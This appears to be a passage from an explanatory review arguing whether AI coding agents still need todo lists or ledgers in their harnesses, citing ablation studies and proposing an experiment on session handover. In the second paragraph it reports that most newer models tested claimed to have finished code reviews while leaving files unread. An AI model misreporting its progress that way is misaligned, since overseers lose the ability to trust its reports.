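The case against ledgers is that they compensate for weaknesses that models are losing. A list kept Nemotron-3 30B from quitting early, but the two strongest models in the same study didn't need it for that. In Zhang and colleagues' procurement projects, it made little difference whether the agent was shown a record or given instructions once it reasoned before each reply. In Anthropic's experience, a list can even hold a good model back. Its notes on Claude Code also cover lists of prohibitions, which can make the newest models' results worse, according to Willison.

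This trend has exceptions. When Fan and colleagues removed Mistral's special tools for reading and editing files, leaving only the command line, its success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 23.2 points. The same change improved the score of Nemotron-3 550B, which is about as strong on that benchmark, by 3.6 points. Developers therefore can't tell from a model's general ability which supports it no longer needs. GPT-5.5 still benefited from a planner, and most of the newer models that Smyth and colleagues tested claimed to have finished reviews in which they had left files unread. A todo list might not fix that, but these false claims show that a model's own judgment of its progress is still unreliable.

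The tasks are also getting longer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites estimates by METR, an AI evaluation group, that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. According to the paper, agents on long tasks often fail to keep an accurate account of the requirements, the finished work and what they have learned, so its harness has an auditor check every change to that account. The argument is plausible, but the harness is not good evidence for it, because when Zou and colleagues tested it on chains of related bugs, the harness fixed slightly fewer bugs than Claude Code alone. Rajasekaran takes the middle position that better models make some parts of a harness unnecessary and others worth building for harder tasks.

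The stronger reply is that the record has users besides the agent doing the work. People use it to check progress, which is the one reason Anthropic still gives for turning its todo tools on. Other agents use it to see which tasks are free and who is working on the rest. A later session starts with an empty context, so it can't remember the earlier work, however capable the model is. A gate, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, also needs a record that the harness can read.

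None of these uses requires a todo tool inside the agent. A team can use its project tracker, and a new session can read the Git history and run the tests. An ablation that measures only the working agent's success doesn't test whether these records are good enough. Removing the list from Claude Code might not lower its scores but might make it harder for a developer to notice that the agent has misunderstood the request.

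To test whether the ledger helps a later session, a researcher could stop an agent halfway through a long project, make two copies of everything, and delete the ledger from one. A new session would then finish each copy from the same code and Git history. Across many projects, the researcher could compare the pairs with McNemar's test and count how often each session repeated finished work or undid an earlier decision.
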